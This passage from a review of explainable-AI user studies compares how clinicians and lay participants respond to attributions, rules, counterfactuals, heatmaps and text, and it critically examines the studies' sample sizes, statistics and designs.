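Attributions came first on every measure. After adjustment for the order of the explanations, the patient and the participant's background, they led by 0.17 to 0.23 points on the three ratings (all p ≤ .01). They also changed 0.24 more ranks than rules did (p = .030) and 0.31 more than counterfactuals did (p = .005).

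The differences are small. Individual ratings typically varied by about 0.9 points, so a lead of 0.2 points is roughly a fifth of that spread. Even for attributions, the average trust rating is about halfway between "neutral" and "agree somewhat".

Participants rated each type of explanation again at the end. Attributions still had a significant lead only on influence, meaning whether the explanations had changed what participants considered important. Their lead in trust was about as large as before (0.24 points, p = .059), but the test was less sensitive because each person gave one rating per type instead of five. The gap in how understandable participants found the explanations had nearly closed, with rules at 0.82 and attributions at 0.85. That may be chance, or participants may have needed several cases to get used to reading rules. If practice matters that much, a short experiment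 will underestimate how useful rules could become.

Physicians' average rating of the importance of explanations rose from 1.50 before the cases to 1.89 afterwards (p = .017), while nurses' average stayed at 1.0. Brown and colleagues suggest that nurses follow fixed protocols more often, so knowing the reason for an alert affects their next steps less.

### Why attributions may have come first

The attribution displays contained more information than the others. They showed the five measurements with the largest scores, plus any measurement that appeared in the rule or the counterfactual for the same patient. Each display had five to seven measurements, while counterfactuals averaged 3.8 measurements and rules averaged 3.8 conditions. Clinicians could therefore see from the attribution the measurements used in the other two explanations, but not how they were used.

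The ranking task also suited attributions, because participants had to name the five most important measurements and the attribution display gave them at least five with importance scores. A rule with two conditions names at most two measurements, even if it describes the model well. The study also had no correct ranking for comparison, so a changed ranking wasn't necessarily a better one.

Format may also have mattered. Attributions and counterfactuals appeared as plots of the patient's measurements over time, while rules appeared only as text. The rules were awkward to read because Anchors tied each condition to an exact moment. One rule required lactate above 1.4 at 20.4 hours after admission and, at 25.8 hours, a breathing rate above 20, a heart rate above 92 and an oxygen setting above 21. Clinicians who think in trends may dislike such a rule without disliking rules in general. Brown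 and colleagues acknowledge that their results may partly reflect how these methods handle data recorded over time.

The choice of patients limits what the ratings can show about safety. The team took five records from the top 5% of risk, altered some measurements to raise the risk further, and had a physician confirm that the patients seemed realistic and in danger. Every alert was therefore apparently justified, so any trust in the network that an explanation added was well placed. Participants had no chance to accept a false alarm or overlook a patient whom the network had missed.

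The table of measurements also limited disagreement, because it included only 13 of the network's 55 inputs, chosen because they appeared in at least one of the explanations. A nurse who would have looked first at another measurement couldn't see it, so the study probably understates how often clinicians and the network rely on different measurements.

### How many clinicians wanted a combination

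At the end, 18 of the 39 participants (46%) said they wanted to see several types of explanation together, and seven of those 18 wanted all three. Brown and colleagues write that clinicians "generally prefer" multiple types, but slightly fewer than half of the participants said this.

In the published counts, 15 of the 18 included attributions in their choice, 15 included counterfactuals and 13 included rules. If the 11 people who didn't want all three each chose two types, then five chose attributions with counterfactuals, three chose attributions with rules, and three chose rules with counterfactuals. With the seven who wanted all three, that makes only ten of the 39 participants, about a quarter, who wanted attributions and rules on the same screen.

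The participants who preferred a combination had seen the explanations only one after another, so they had to imagine a combined screen. They might have found a real one more helpful, or more crowded, than they imagined. The doctors and students in the chest X-ray experiment, by contrast, ranked a combination after using it.

Each time participants saw a new explanation of the same patient, they started from their previous ranking, and they made fewer changes after later explanations than after earlier ones. The first explanation may have already given them most of what they could use, leaving little for other forms to add. They may also have settled on an answer or grown tired of revising it.

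Participants agreed much more about length. Thirty of 39 preferred an attribution with only the few most important measurements, and 32 of 38 preferred a rule with only the few most important conditions. Shortening an attribution only hides the smaller scores, but removing a condition from an anchor changes its meaning. The remaining conditions may not be enough to keep the prediction the same, so the anchor's precision could fall below the required 95%. A designer who shortens rules to suit clinicians would have to measure the rules' precision again.

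Brown and colleagues recommend attributions as the main explanation, supplemented by rules or counterfactuals. This design is sensible to try, but the ratings don't show that adding rules or counterfactuals would improve on attributions alone.

### The same forms written by hand and as arguments

Schoonderwoerd and colleagues (2021) had already compared attributions, rules and counterfactuals in a study with clinicians, *Human-centered XAI*. Brown and colleagues consider it the study most similar to theirs and report that it measured trust in the model and understanding of both the model and the explanation. However, its predictions and explanations were written by hand, and it measured an explanation's influence only through clinicians' own reports.

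Handwritten explanations are useful for studying a form of explanation at its best. A designer can write a short rule about conditions that doctors care about, while software may produce a rule with six conditions tied to odd moments in the patient's stay. If clinicians like handwritten rules but dislike those from Anchors, the problem lies in how Anchors generates rules. Comparing the two in one study would help to separate clinicians' opinions of rules from their opinions of the software.

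Liedeker, Sanchez-Graillet and colleagues (2025), in *A User Study Evaluating Argumentative Explanations in Diagnostic Decision Support*, removed the differences in format by turning every explanation into sentences. Eight physicians from two German epilepsy departments read ten real cases of patients who had briefly lost consciousness. The possible diagnoses were an epileptic seizure, fainting, and a psychogenic seizure, which looks like epilepsy but has a psychological cause. After giving their own diagnosis and reasons, the physicians rated three arguments for each case:

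- an attribution argument named two features of the case that made the diagnosis likely;
- a counterfactual argument named features that would have made each of the other two diagnoses likely;
- an exclusion argument named features that ruled out each of the other two diagnoses.

The physicians found the attribution arguments the easiest to understand and the most plausible. They also rated them the most complete, although these arguments named only two features and the others named two for every alternative diagnosis. Attributions also did best in the study by Brown and colleagues, where they had the most features rather than the fewest, so the amount of information is unlikely to be the only reason that clinicians rate them highly.

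The attribution arguments had another advantage because of how the team built them. A computer model of the three conditions made the diagnosis, and LIME identified the features that influenced it most. If medical experts had not listed one of these features as relevant to the diagnosis, the team replaced it with a less influential feature from the list. This makes the argument more plausible but less faithful to the model, and it could hide a model's reliance on medically irrelevant features.

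Despite the good ratings, most of the physicians would not have used any of the three arguments to explain a case to a colleague. In interviews, they said they didn't know how reliable the explanations were or how certain the model was. They also objected to getting the same types of argument for every case, because they expected a difficult case to need a different explanation from an obvious one.

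The experts' own explanations were more varied. They often called a case typical of a condition, listed symptoms or ruled out alternatives, and sometimes combined these in one sentence. For example, one physician called the history and the seizure typical and added that nothing suggested another diagnosis. This gives some support to combined explanations, since experts evidently find it natural to argue for one diagnosis and against the others together.

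But the physicians rated the generated exclusion arguments poorly, even though they often used exclusion themselves. When a doctor writes that nothing suggests another diagnosis, a colleague can assume that she has considered the whole case, which can't be assumed of a template that rules out fainting based on two features. Copying the forms of explanation that experts use may therefore not be enough if the software can't determine when each form is appropriate.

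The study could barely test whether any of the arguments improved diagnosis, because all eight physicians correctly diagnosed eight of the ten cases before they saw an explanation. In the other two cases, the only exceptions were two participants who gave no answer.

### A brain-tumour system with heatmaps and rules

In *Fusion-Based Brain Tumor Classification Using Deep Learning and Explainable AI*, Filvantorkaman, Piri and colleagues (2025) asked radiologists to rate heatmaps and rules together. Their system classifies tumours in brain scans as glioma, meningioma or pituitary adenoma. Its screen shows the scan, the label, a heatmap from a refined version of Grad-CAM, and a clinical rule if one applies. One rule suggests glioblastoma, a type of glioma, when the tumour has a bright ring and covers at least 4 square centimetres. Another suggests pituitary adenoma when a midline tumour near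 the pituitary gland covers less than 1 square centimetre.

The radiologists rated the explanations 4.4 out of 5 on average for usefulness in understanding the prediction, and 4.0 for how well the heatmap matched the area they expected. The paper reports three radiologists in its methods but five in its abstract and conclusion. The table of scores also lists five people, and the 4.4 average is correct only if all five are included.

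In their comments, radiologists said that the heatmap and the rule together increased their confidence in a diagnosis. They didn't rate either form alone, so the heatmap might have received the same 4.4 rating without rules. The question also didn't cover whether the explanation helped them notice a wrong label.

Five sample cases show why that matters. A rule applied in three of them, and each time it agreed with the label, which was correct. In another case, the system misclassified a meningioma as a glioma, and no rule applied. The heatmap didn't reveal the error either, since it closely overlapped the tumour that radiologists had outlined (a Dice score of 0.86, where 1 is a perfect match). A radiologist could reasonably have given that heatmap full marks for location, because the system had found the tumour even though it misidentified it.

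If the radiologists rated these same five cases, as seems likely, they saw a rule in only three. The average of 4.4 would then mix opinions of heatmaps shown with rules and opinions of heatmaps shown alone.

Like the prescribing heuristics in the antidepressant study, these rules come from medical knowledge and don't explain the AI. The team applied them after the network made its prediction, using the heatmap and an outline of the tumour, so a rule that agrees with the label is only partly independent support for it. Showing such a rule as a separate check would be more accurate than presenting it as the network's reasoning, and could be more useful, particularly if the screen stated clearly when a rule contradicted the label or when none applied.

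### When the forms disagree

Experts who see several forms of explanation will sometimes find that the forms disagree. *Going Beyond Model-Centric XAI towards Human-Centric Explanations* (Kathirgamanathan, Andrienko and Andrienko, 2026) presents a display designed to make such disagreements easy to find. Its example is a model of 100 decision trees that classifies the movements of fishing vessels as forward movement, trawling, entering or leaving port, or anchoring. The model is right 97% of the time. The team extracted 9,515 rules from the trees and computed attributions with LIME and two ways of calculating SHAP scores, TreeSHAP and KernelSHAP.

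The display has one grid for each type of movement. Each row is a feature, such as the vessel's median speed, and each column is a range of its values. Red means values in that range count towards the prediction, and blue means they count against it. Each cell also contains a square, which is larger when more rules use that range. A large square in a red cell indicates that the rules and attributions agree, while a large square in a blue cell suggests a conflict.

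The methods mostly agreed on speed but disagreed on curvature, which measures how much a vessel turns. In KernelSHAP, LIME and the rules, a nearly straight course counted towards forward movement, while in TreeSHAP it counted against it. The team agreed with the majority, because a vessel moving forward should have a fairly straight course.

That conclusion may be right, but knowledge of ships tests whether an explanation is plausible, not whether it is faithful to the model. TreeSHAP calculates SHAP scores directly from the structure of the trees, whereas KernelSHAP estimates them by testing the model on altered inputs. LIME also relies on altered inputs, so its agreement with KernelSHAP could reflect a shared error. The model may also really treat straight courses oddly in combination with other features, and TreeSHAP alone may have detected this.

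One could test this directly by lowering the curvature of recorded courses, leaving the other features unchanged, and checking whether the model's score for forward movement rises or falls. The test wouldn't be perfect, because some of the altered courses might be physically impossible, but it would measure the model's response instead of relying on how many explanations agree.

Kathirgamanathan and colleagues suggest giving less weight to a method, or removing it from the display, if it repeatedly disagrees with both expert knowledge and the other methods. This could make the display worse at exposing the model's errors, which is its most valuable use. For example, if many zigzag courses were mislabelled as forward movement in the training data, the model might learn to count straight courses against forward movement. A faithful method would show this, and experts would remove the method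 because its output looked wrong.

The team explored the example themselves and did not test the display with experts, so the example shows that a combined display can reveal disagreements, but not that experts would notice them, interpret them correctly or use them to find faults in the model. The display also summarises the model's behaviour over many vessels instead of explaining one prediction. It counts rules without showing which conditions belong together, so an expert can't read a complete rule from it.

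Some explanations that seem to disagree are compatible. In the example that Brown and colleagues print, the rule and the counterfactual both involve heart rate, breathing rate and the oxygen setting, but only the rule includes lactate and only the counterfactual includes blood pressure. A nurse might conclude from this difference that one of them is wrong, but both can be true of the same patient, because the rule lists conditions that are enough to keep the alert and the counterfactual lists changes that are enough to remove it.

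A combined explanation therefore needs a sentence that explains what each part means, or readers may treat harmless differences between the parts as warnings. Interviews are a good way to test that sentence. If several nurses in a row think the counterfactual contradicts the rule, the wording has failed, and the team can rewrite it without running an experiment.

### Interviews about a crowded dashboard

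In *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot*, Zhu, Sui and colleagues (2026) tested a combined display with people who had used it to assess patients. Their system, AICare, estimates the risk of death within a year for people on dialysis and the risk of premature birth for women carrying more than one baby. It shows a curve of the patient's risk over time, a list of measurements with importance scores, a summary and advice written by a language model, and charts comparing the patient with others.

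The 16 participants came from three hospital departments in China. Eleven were physicians, and the rest were nurses, students and an intern. Each assessed five patients with AICare and five with a static table of the same records, without AI. Some used AICare first and others the table.

| | Table without AI | AICare | p | Participants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mental workload (0 to 100) | 47.5 | 41.6 | .023 | 16 |
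| Confidence (1 to 5) | 3.29 | 3.71 | .018 | 16 |
| Correct assessments | 62.5% | 72.5% | .62 | 8 |
| Seconds per patient | 113 | 118 | .77 | 12 |

Participants felt less burdened and more confident with AICare, but it is unclear whether they judged patients better. They made 29 correct assessments out of 40 with AICare and 25 out of 40 without it. The three junior clinicians among them made 9 correct assessments out of 15 with AICare, down from 11 without it. That drop could easily be chance, but it leaves open the possibility that some people became more confident without becoming more accurate.

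A chart of the patient's measurements, without predictions or explanations, might have reduced workload as much as AICare did. AICare plots these measurements over time, while participants without it had to work out trends from a table.

Participants rated the parts of the display as similarly useful, with averages ranging from 77 out of 100 for the comparison charts to 83 for the risk curve. In interviews, one obstetrician thought the comparison charts took too long to learn and would mainly suit engineers checking the model. Several participants found the risk curve messy or overwhelming once other measurements were drawn over it. A senior kidney specialist called the written advice boilerplate, and an obstetrician wanted the risk at particular weeks of pregnancy, such as week 28 or 34, instead of general text.

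The interviews also exposed a contradiction between forms of explanation. The written summary flagged a digestive disease for a patient whose record had a zero for that condition. A chief physician said that doctors can't trust a system whose conclusions defy clinical common sense. She could tell from the contradiction that the text was faulty, but not whether the risk estimate was wrong, so she might have dismissed a good prediction because of an error in the summary.

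Experts responded better to a system that disagreed with them when its reason seemed plausible. One kidney specialist usually looked at albumin and potassium, but AICare drew her attention to sodium and parathyroid hormone. She said this broadened her thinking and would lead her to check the literature. Another specialist distrusted the system when it emphasised a measurement she considered unimportant in that context.

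A small group is not a serious weakness for findings like these. One chief physician is enough to show that the text can contradict the patient's record, and a few complaints about overlapping curves are enough to justify redrawing them. Interviews can't show how often such problems occur in ordinary use or whether fixing them would prevent wrong decisions. People also can't report mistakes they didn't notice, including most cases where they followed bad advice.

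In screen recordings, nine senior clinicians moved the cursor over points on the risk curve more often than three junior ones did, and switched more often between past and current measurements. Zhu and colleagues interpret this as experts testing the AI's reasoning. This interpretation fits what senior clinicians said in interviews, but some of the extra cursor movement could also come from trying to read a crowded chart.

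The team recommends initially showing only the overall risk trend and the three most important factors, making everything else available on request, and linking each written claim to the data behind it. The trainee eye doctors in the *Co-Annotator* study made similar requests, and most of the clinicians Brown and colleagues surveyed also wanted shorter explanations. Across these different tasks, clinicians agree more about keeping each form of explanation short than about how many forms to show.

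### Heatmaps of muscle disease

Abbaspour Onari, Magister and colleagues (2025), in *Multimodal Attention-Aware Fusion for Diagnosing Distal Myopathy*, asked seven radiologists to evaluate heatmaps for a group of inherited muscle diseases. The system combines two networks that process the same scan, one for the overall picture and the other for local detail. The radiologists saw the result as a heatmap, so despite the word "multimodal" in the title, the study involves one kind of patient data and one form of explanation.

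Combining the networks made the diagnoses more accurate, but in the evaluation the heatmaps still lacked anatomical precision and clinical usefulness. Precision matters in these diseases because usually only one or two muscle groups look abnormal in an image. The two networks record their features on grids of 7 by 7 and 14 by 14 cells, which are coarse for separating neighbouring muscles.

The study's method is better than only asking for ratings. The radiologists marked the abnormal areas on the same images themselves, and the team compared their marks with the heatmaps and with a senior radiologist's outlines. This can show whether a heatmap differs from an expert's marks by more than experts differ from each other. It also makes a rating of "too vague" easier to interpret, because the researchers can see what the radiologist would have marked instead. However, only five of the muscle images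 had outlines from the senior radiologist, so the comparison covers very few cases.

Abbaspour Onari and colleagues advise against relying on agreement with expert outlines alone, since a network may use different evidence than a radiologist does. They therefore also tested faithfulness by removing parts of the image step by step.

Complaints about anatomy suggest that a written label could help by naming the affected muscle, which a blurred patch can't do. But if software derived the name from the same patch, it might name the neighbouring muscle, and the label would be more precise than the evidence behind it. Radiologists could say in an interview whether they want the name, but to learn whether it leads them to the right diagnosis, researchers would have to include some wrong names and score the decisions.

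## Comprehension experiments with non-experts, and whether they carry over

Few of the clinicians who asked for several explanations together were tested on whether they understood them better that way. Some online experiments did score people's answers with each explanation alone and with both. These comparisons are cleaner than the clinical ones but less directly relevant to experts, because most of the participants were crowdworkers, who are paid to do short tasks online.

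### Words, colours and both for a Bayesian network

A Bayesian network is a diagram of variables joined by arrows, used to calculate how evidence about some variables changes the probability of others. People often struggle to follow the reasoning in these networks, despite their reputation for being readable by design. In *Comparing verbal, visual and combined explanations for Bayesian Network inferences*, Nyberg, Mascaro and colleagues (2025) tested ways of explaining the networks to 124 people in the UK, 95 of whom had little or no experience with them.

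One of the test networks concerned Dermascare, an invented skin condition that people might get from visiting a certain beach or using a certain sunscreen. The team calculated how much each piece of evidence changed the probability of Dermascare, given everything else known. Learning that someone had used the sunscreen raised the probability by 28 percentage points. Sunscreen users were more likely to have visited the beach, which added 32 points, while the sunscreen's direct effect subtracted 4.

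The verbal explanation described these effects in sentences, with a fixed phrase for each size of effect, such as "greatly increases". The visual explanation coloured the diagram on a matching scale and animated one path of arrows at a time. Each group of 30 to 32 participants saw the words, the visuals, both or neither. The words and visuals contained almost the same information, so the experiment compared two ways of displaying one explanation more than it compared two forms of explanation.

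Everyone answered 40 multiple-choice questions. Eleven were about the impact of a finding, six were about the paths through which a finding had its effect, and seven were about common effects, where one symptom has two possible causes. For example, peeling skin is weaker evidence of Dermascare if the person also has a genetic mutation that causes peeling.

The table shows odds ratios. The odds of a correct answer are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong. A ratio of 4 means an explanation made those odds four times as high.

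| | Impact of a finding | Common effects | Paths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words, compared with neither | 10.1 | 3.9 | 4.1 |
| Visuals, compared with neither | 5.6 | 2.7 | 4.6 |
| Both, compared with neither | 13.5 | 5.2 | 9.1 |
| Both, compared with the better single display | 1.3 (p = 0.88) | 1.3 (p = 0.91) | 2.0 (p = 0.17) |

The combination ranked first on all three kinds of question, but it never significantly beat the better single display. It significantly beat visuals on questions about the impact of findings (p = 0.007), where words were the stronger single display. The paper also claims that the combination significantly beat words on questions about paths, but its table gives p = 0.075 for that comparison, and visuals did slightly better than words on those questions.

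An odds ratio of 1.3 could still matter. If people with the better display were right 75% of the time, the combination would raise that to about 80%. With groups this small, the 95% interval for the impact questions runs from roughly 70% to 87%, so the combination could have lowered accuracy somewhat or raised it a lot.

The combined display came closer to a significant advantage on questions about paths. The published figures imply uncorrected p-values of about 0.013 against words alone and 0.03 against visuals alone, so the combination would have beaten both at the usual 5% threshold if the team had asked only about paths. But the team planned this comparison for four kinds of question, and correcting the 0.03 for four tests gives 0.12, which is above the threshold.

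The benefits of the two displays overlapped heavily. If the displays had helped independently, people with both would have had about 57 times the baseline odds on the impact questions (10.1 × 5.6), but their odds were 13.5 times the baseline. One would expect this if the second display mostly repeats the first.

Repetition can still be useful when nobody knows which display will work better. Showing only visuals would have reduced accuracy on the impact questions, and showing only words would probably have reduced it on the path questions. Showing both avoided these losses and didn't seem to overwhelm people. On a five-point scale, participants with both displays rated the difficulty of the two test networks at 2.8 and 3.0, while those with a single display rated it between 3.3 and 3.6.

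### Reading an answer off the screen

The explanations in this experiment raised accuracy by 21 to 51 percentage points over no explanation. The melanoma and brain-scan explanations raised it by 1 to 3 points over the AI's label alone. The difference is probably mainly because many of the answers in this experiment were on the screen. One question was how strongly the sunscreen affected the probability of Dermascare by way of the beach, and the text stated that this path "greatly increases" it. Explanations in words had a particular advantage because the questions and answers were also in words.

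Three questions required an extra step of reasoning. One asked how the probability of Dermascare would change if the person had also eaten a certain ice cream. Participants had to recall from the story that eating the ice cream made a visit to the beach more likely, and then apply what they had learned about the path from the beach. No explanation significantly improved answers to these questions, which Nyberg and colleagues attribute to the limited training. Three questions are too few to rule out a benefit, but a clinician would face this kind of problem more often than they would look up a phrase.

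The conditions also favoured the combination in ways that a clinic wouldn't. People earned 25 pence for every correct answer and practised with their own type of explanation beforehand. Those who got visuals had to play the animations before they could continue, so nobody could ignore half of the combined explanation, as a busy doctor could.

Chance differences between the groups may have made visuals look weaker than they are. The visuals group scored 0.43 on a test of spatial reasoning, compared with 0.60 for the group with both displays. The team's conclusions did not change when they adjusted for this. Still, visuals might do better with people who are good at reading diagrams, as many radiologists presumably are.

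### Naming and outlining facial movements

Words and pictures differed more in content in *Explaining Facial Expression Recognition* (Nahulanthran, Tian and colleagues, 2025), an experiment in which 280 lay people predicted the output of a network that recognises emotions in photographs. The explanations used action units, the standard facial movements that also appear in Finzel's work on pain. Text explanations named the movements, such as a raised inner brow or a wrinkled nose. Visual explanations outlined the parts of the face involved, which showed that the brow mattered but not that it was raised.

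One group of 40 saw the text, another the outlines, a third both, and a fourth no explanation. Three more groups saw heatmap-like masks from LIME, SHAP or a saliency method. After studying 14 examples with the network's labels, participants saw 28 new faces without labels. For each face, they chose the emotion they saw and the emotion they expected the network to choose. The network was wrong on half of the new faces.

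People given text (p = 0.0002) or text with outlines (p < 0.0001) predicted the network better than people given no explanation. The combination also beat outlines alone (p = 0.0001). According to the discussion section, it beat each of its parts, but the results contain no significant advantage over text alone. Only the benefit of adding text to outlines is therefore well supported.

These predictions are also vulnerable to the answer leakage that affected earlier simulation tests, because the explanation described the same face whose label people had to guess. The software component that detected the action units took the network's emotion scores as one of its inputs, so the list of movements was partly based on the answer.

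Nahulanthran and colleagues also checked whether participants expected the network to agree with them when it was right and to disagree with them when it was wrong. This second measure is closer to what a decision-maker needs. The network was wrong on exactly half of the faces, so someone who always expected agreement, or always expected disagreement, would have scored 50%. Text, outlines and the two combined each improved this score compared with no explanation (p < 0.0001), with no significant difference between them. Explanations did not significantly improve participants' own recognition of the emotions (p = 0.39).

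On this measure, one form was about as good as two. The outlines apparently gave people enough to suspect an error, even when they couldn't tell which wrong emotion the network had chosen. That might be enough for a specialist, who can work out the right answer once she has reason to doubt the label.

### Charts, text and speech with advice that was always right

Robbemond, Inel and Gadiraju (2022), in *Understanding the Role of Explanation Modality in AI-assisted Decision-making*, tested a decision instead of a prediction. Each of the 375 online participants rated the credibility of four statements from fact-checking websites on a scale from 1 to 100, which the team divided into four equal bands. Five groups got help from a simulated AI, which reported how likely the statement was to be true, how many articles supported or opposed it, and how credible the sources were. Each of these groups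 received the information in a different format, either text, speech, charts, charts with text, or charts with speech. A sixth group had no AI.

| Help from the AI | Statements placed in the right band |
|---|---|
| None | 34.1% |
| Charts | 38.6% |
| Text | 47.2% |
| Charts and text | 49.6% |
| Speech | 55.6% |
| Charts and speech | 55.3% |

Adding text or speech to charts helped considerably. Adding charts to text gained 2.4 points and adding them to speech lost 0.3, but neither difference was significant. With about 240 ratings per group, the margin of error on these differences is at least 9 points, so charts could still provide a useful gain, although the experiment found no evidence of one.

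The advice came from the fact-checkers' verdicts, so it was always right, as in the strep throat study. In the chest X-ray experiment, text seemed to make people readier to agree with the advice. The same effect here would therefore look like better judgement. Accuracy rose from 35.5% on the first statement to 63.2% on the fourth, and people who had been sceptical at first changed the most. They may have learned to use the explanations, or only that it was safe to agree.

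The group without explanations also had no advice, so comparisons with it don't isolate the effect of the explanations. The differences between the five forms of help are easier to interpret, because all five conveyed the same facts. Charts may have done worst because people had to work out the verdict from them, while the text and speech stated it.

### Repeating information and adding it

In all three experiments, the combination did clearly better than the weaker display but not reliably better than the stronger one. A composite of four explanations also did not beat the best single explanation when students predicted a model's output. But on the husky pictures in the CRAFT experiment, concepts with locations beat the better single form by almost 10 points.

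The studies differ in how much the second form of explanation added. In CRAFT, it showed people something they couldn't learn from the first, such as which part of the animal a concept referred to. The charts and text about credibility contained the same facts, as did most of the words and colours in the Bayesian network. The facial outlines added little to a list that already named the brow and the nose. This suggests that a second form is most useful when it adds information missing from the first, and that repeating the same information mainly helps when one of the displays is poorly chosen.

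Rules may still add something to heatmaps despite these results, because an anchor and a heatmap have less content in common than a chart and a sentence about the same numbers. But the composite contained both a rule and a feature attribution and brought no clear benefit, which shows that different content isn't always enough, and that it also has to be what the task requires.

### What people prefer and what they understand

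Lay people, like clinicians, tend to say they want more than one explanation. *Designing and Personalising Hybrid Multi-Modal Health Explanations for Lay Users* (Szymanski, Conati and colleagues, 2023) tested an app that recommends exercises and advice to people with chronic pain. All 262 participants had experienced such pain. The visual explanation listed the themes in what a person had told the app and highlighted those that mattered most for the recommendation. The text explanation gave a reason, for example that negative emotions increase the perception of pain and that mindfulness can reduce them. Unlike the text about credibility, this text added medical information that the visual explanation lacked.

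Each person used the app with either a visual or a text explanation, and then with both. Of those who started with the visual, 83.7% preferred the combination, as did 73.7% of those who started with the text. People said that the text gave them more detail and that the visual made the screen quicker to scan and more engaging. But everyone saw the combination second, when they already knew the app, and nobody compared all three versions.

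The preference for the combination is better established than any change in the ratings. The paper reports a significant increase in perceived usefulness (p < 0.001) but not in trust, transparency, persuasiveness or satisfaction. That increase is hard to reconcile with another of its tables, which covers about 90% of the participants and implies that their usefulness ratings fell by about 1 point out of 100. A later article, *Designing and Personalising Hybrid Health Explanations for Lay Users* (2026), describes what appears to be the same experiment and reports significant increases in all five ratings. The two accounts can't both be right unless the later one used a different analysis.

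The researchers also measured need for cognition, which is how much a person enjoys activities that require thinking. Participants who scored high rated the combination 4.0 points lower for trust than the single explanation, while those who scored low rated it 1.9 points higher (p = 0.024). Ratings of transparency and perceived usefulness followed the same pattern. The differences are small for a 100-point scale, and correcting for having tested five ratings would raise the p-value to 0.12. Most people in both groups still preferred the combination.

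The experiment did not test whether anyone understood the recommendations better. This matters because a 2021 study by the same group, which compared lay and expert users of visual, textual and hybrid explanations, had found a conflict between preference and understanding. According to Robbemond and colleagues, participants preferred graphical explanations but were better at identifying a news article's reading time with text. Szymanski and colleagues add that the lay users didn't realise they were doing worse with the form they preferred. They also cite the 2021 study as evidence that hybrid explanations can improve lay people's understanding.

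### The expertise-reversal effect

Research on learning offers a reason to expect experts to react differently. According to cognitive load theory, people can hold only a few new pieces of information in mind at once, so teaching works best when it doesn't waste that capacity. A beginner looking at a circuit diagram may need a sentence that explains what each switch does. An electrician doesn't need that sentence, but she may still read it and have to match it to the diagram. Researchers have found that guidance that helps beginners can stop helping, or even do harm, as people learn more, which is known as the expertise-reversal effect.

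The same theory gives a reason to combine forms. Pictures and speech use partly separate capacities, so people should be able to take in more from a picture with speech than from a picture with written text. In the credibility experiment, accuracy was 55.3% for charts with speech and 49.6% for charts with text. But speech alone did just as well as charts with speech, so the advantage probably came from the speech itself, which is harder to skim than text.

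If expertise reversal applies to AI explanations, a combination should work better than the best single form for novices, but no better, or worse, for experts. Testing this requires novices and experts to judge the same cases with each form alone and with the forms combined. None of the studies described here that scored answers reports that comparison.

The closest evidence comes from *The Role of Explainability in Collaborative Human-AI Disinformation Detection* (Schmitt, Villa-Arenas and colleagues, 2024), in which 406 crowdworkers and 27 journalists judged whether news items were true, first alone and then with a simulated AI. People had prepared the AI's explanations by hand, so these were closer to what an ideal system would produce than to what a current one does. Some explanations highlighted passages in the article, and others were free text that could include facts from outside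 sources such as fact-checking websites.

Schmitt and colleagues report that free text improved the crowdworkers' performance but had no influence on the journalists'. Explanations also increased perceived usefulness, understandability and trust, and they could lead crowdworkers to trust the AI blindly when it was wrong. The free-text results fit the milder half of the prediction, that help for novices becomes unnecessary for experts, but they don't show that such help makes experts perform worse. With only 27 journalists, the study could easily have missed a modest gain or loss.

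Journalists may have failed to benefit for reasons other than an overloaded memory. They may have recognised false stories without help, or hesitated to accept an AI's account of facts they would normally check themselves. To separate these explanations, researchers could measure whether journalists read the text, how long they took, and whether they already had the right answer.

The results for need for cognition resemble an expertise reversal in that the two groups' ratings moved in opposite directions, but the groups differed in how much they enjoy difficult thinking, not in what they know about pain, and the ratings didn't measure understanding. Other studies point the other way. In the first melanoma experiment, dermatologists with more experience of dermoscopy benefited slightly more from the explanation, and in the transfusion experiment, senior doctors changed their estimates most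 when the AI gave reasons. Together, these data don't settle whether combined explanations have an expertise-reversal effect.

### Which results might apply to experts

A medical expert can still be a beginner at reading explanations. A dermatologist knows what an irregular border looks like and why it matters, but she may never have seen an anchor rule. If cognitive load theory is right, telling her that melanomas often have irregular borders would waste her time. Telling her that the rule describes the classifier, and that 0.97 isn't the probability of cancer, could prevent a mistake.

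The findings about unfamiliar displays are therefore the most likely to apply to her. Lay people did worse when they had to interpret charts or outlines without words, and specialists in the Alzheimer's study also found SHAP scores hard to understand without further explanation, so adding a few words to an unfamiliar graphic is a sensible precaution for both groups. The evidence from lay people for adding a graphic to clear text is weaker. However, adding a heatmap to text helped doctors and students reading X-rays resist wrong advice. The lay experiment on credibility couldn't have detected that benefit, because its AI was never wrong.

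Findings that depend on participants not knowing the subject are less likely to carry over to experts. Nyberg and colleagues invented a disease and gave each network two versions with different correct answers, so that nobody could succeed through common sense. This was a good way to measure what people learned from the explanation alone. But a dermatologist can judge many moles correctly from her own knowledge while ignoring the explanation. The gain from any explanation should therefore be smaller for her, and so should the difference between one form of explanation and two.

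An experiment could test this by showing dermatologists and medical students the same moles, some with wrong labels, with a heatmap, a rule or both. It would mainly test whether the combination's advantage over the better single form differs between the two groups. Detecting a 5-point difference in that advantage would take about 2,500 independent decisions per condition in each group. If each dermatologist read 80 cases per condition, or 240 in total, the experiment would need at least 32 dermatologists.

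## What systematic reviews add

Most of the experiments described so far were too small to detect an advantage of a few percentage points. A systematic review can help by gathering all the studies that meet stated criteria. Some reviewers use vote counting, which tallies how many studies had a favourable result. Others do a meta-analysis, which averages the effect sizes and gives more weight to precise studies. For AI explanations, the vote counts look much more encouraging than the averages.

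### Two reviews that counted studies

*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* covers 51 studies found in a search up to November 2025. The reviewers classed the effect of explanations on each directly measured outcome as positive, mixed, absent or negative.

| Outcome | Studies | Positive | Mixed | No effect | Negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding | 33 | 25 | 6 | 0 | 2 |
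| Trust or confidence | 33 | 24 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| Diagnostic decisions | 34 | 23 | 6 | 4 | 1 |
| Clinical usefulness | 22 | 20 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Safety when the AI is wrong | 6 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Explanations did best on clinical usefulness, which studies often measured with clinicians' ratings. They did worst on safety, which only six studies tested directly, for example by including cases the AI had misclassified. In one of the two studies with a positive safety result, ten clinicians saw evidence both for and against a diagnosis. That study combined opposing arguments rather than different forms of explanation, but it suggests that a second explanation may help more if it can contradict the first.

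Four of the 51 studies involved real or nearly real patients. In one, 45 emergency physicians saw an AI's predictions with heatmaps during their normal work and did not change their diagnoses. Another reported significantly better diagnosis across three centres.

*How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians' Trust* (Rosenbacke, Melhus and colleagues, 2024) found only ten studies that measured how explanations affect practising clinicians' trust. Explanations increased trust in five of them and showed no clear effect in three. In the other two, trust varied with the explanation.

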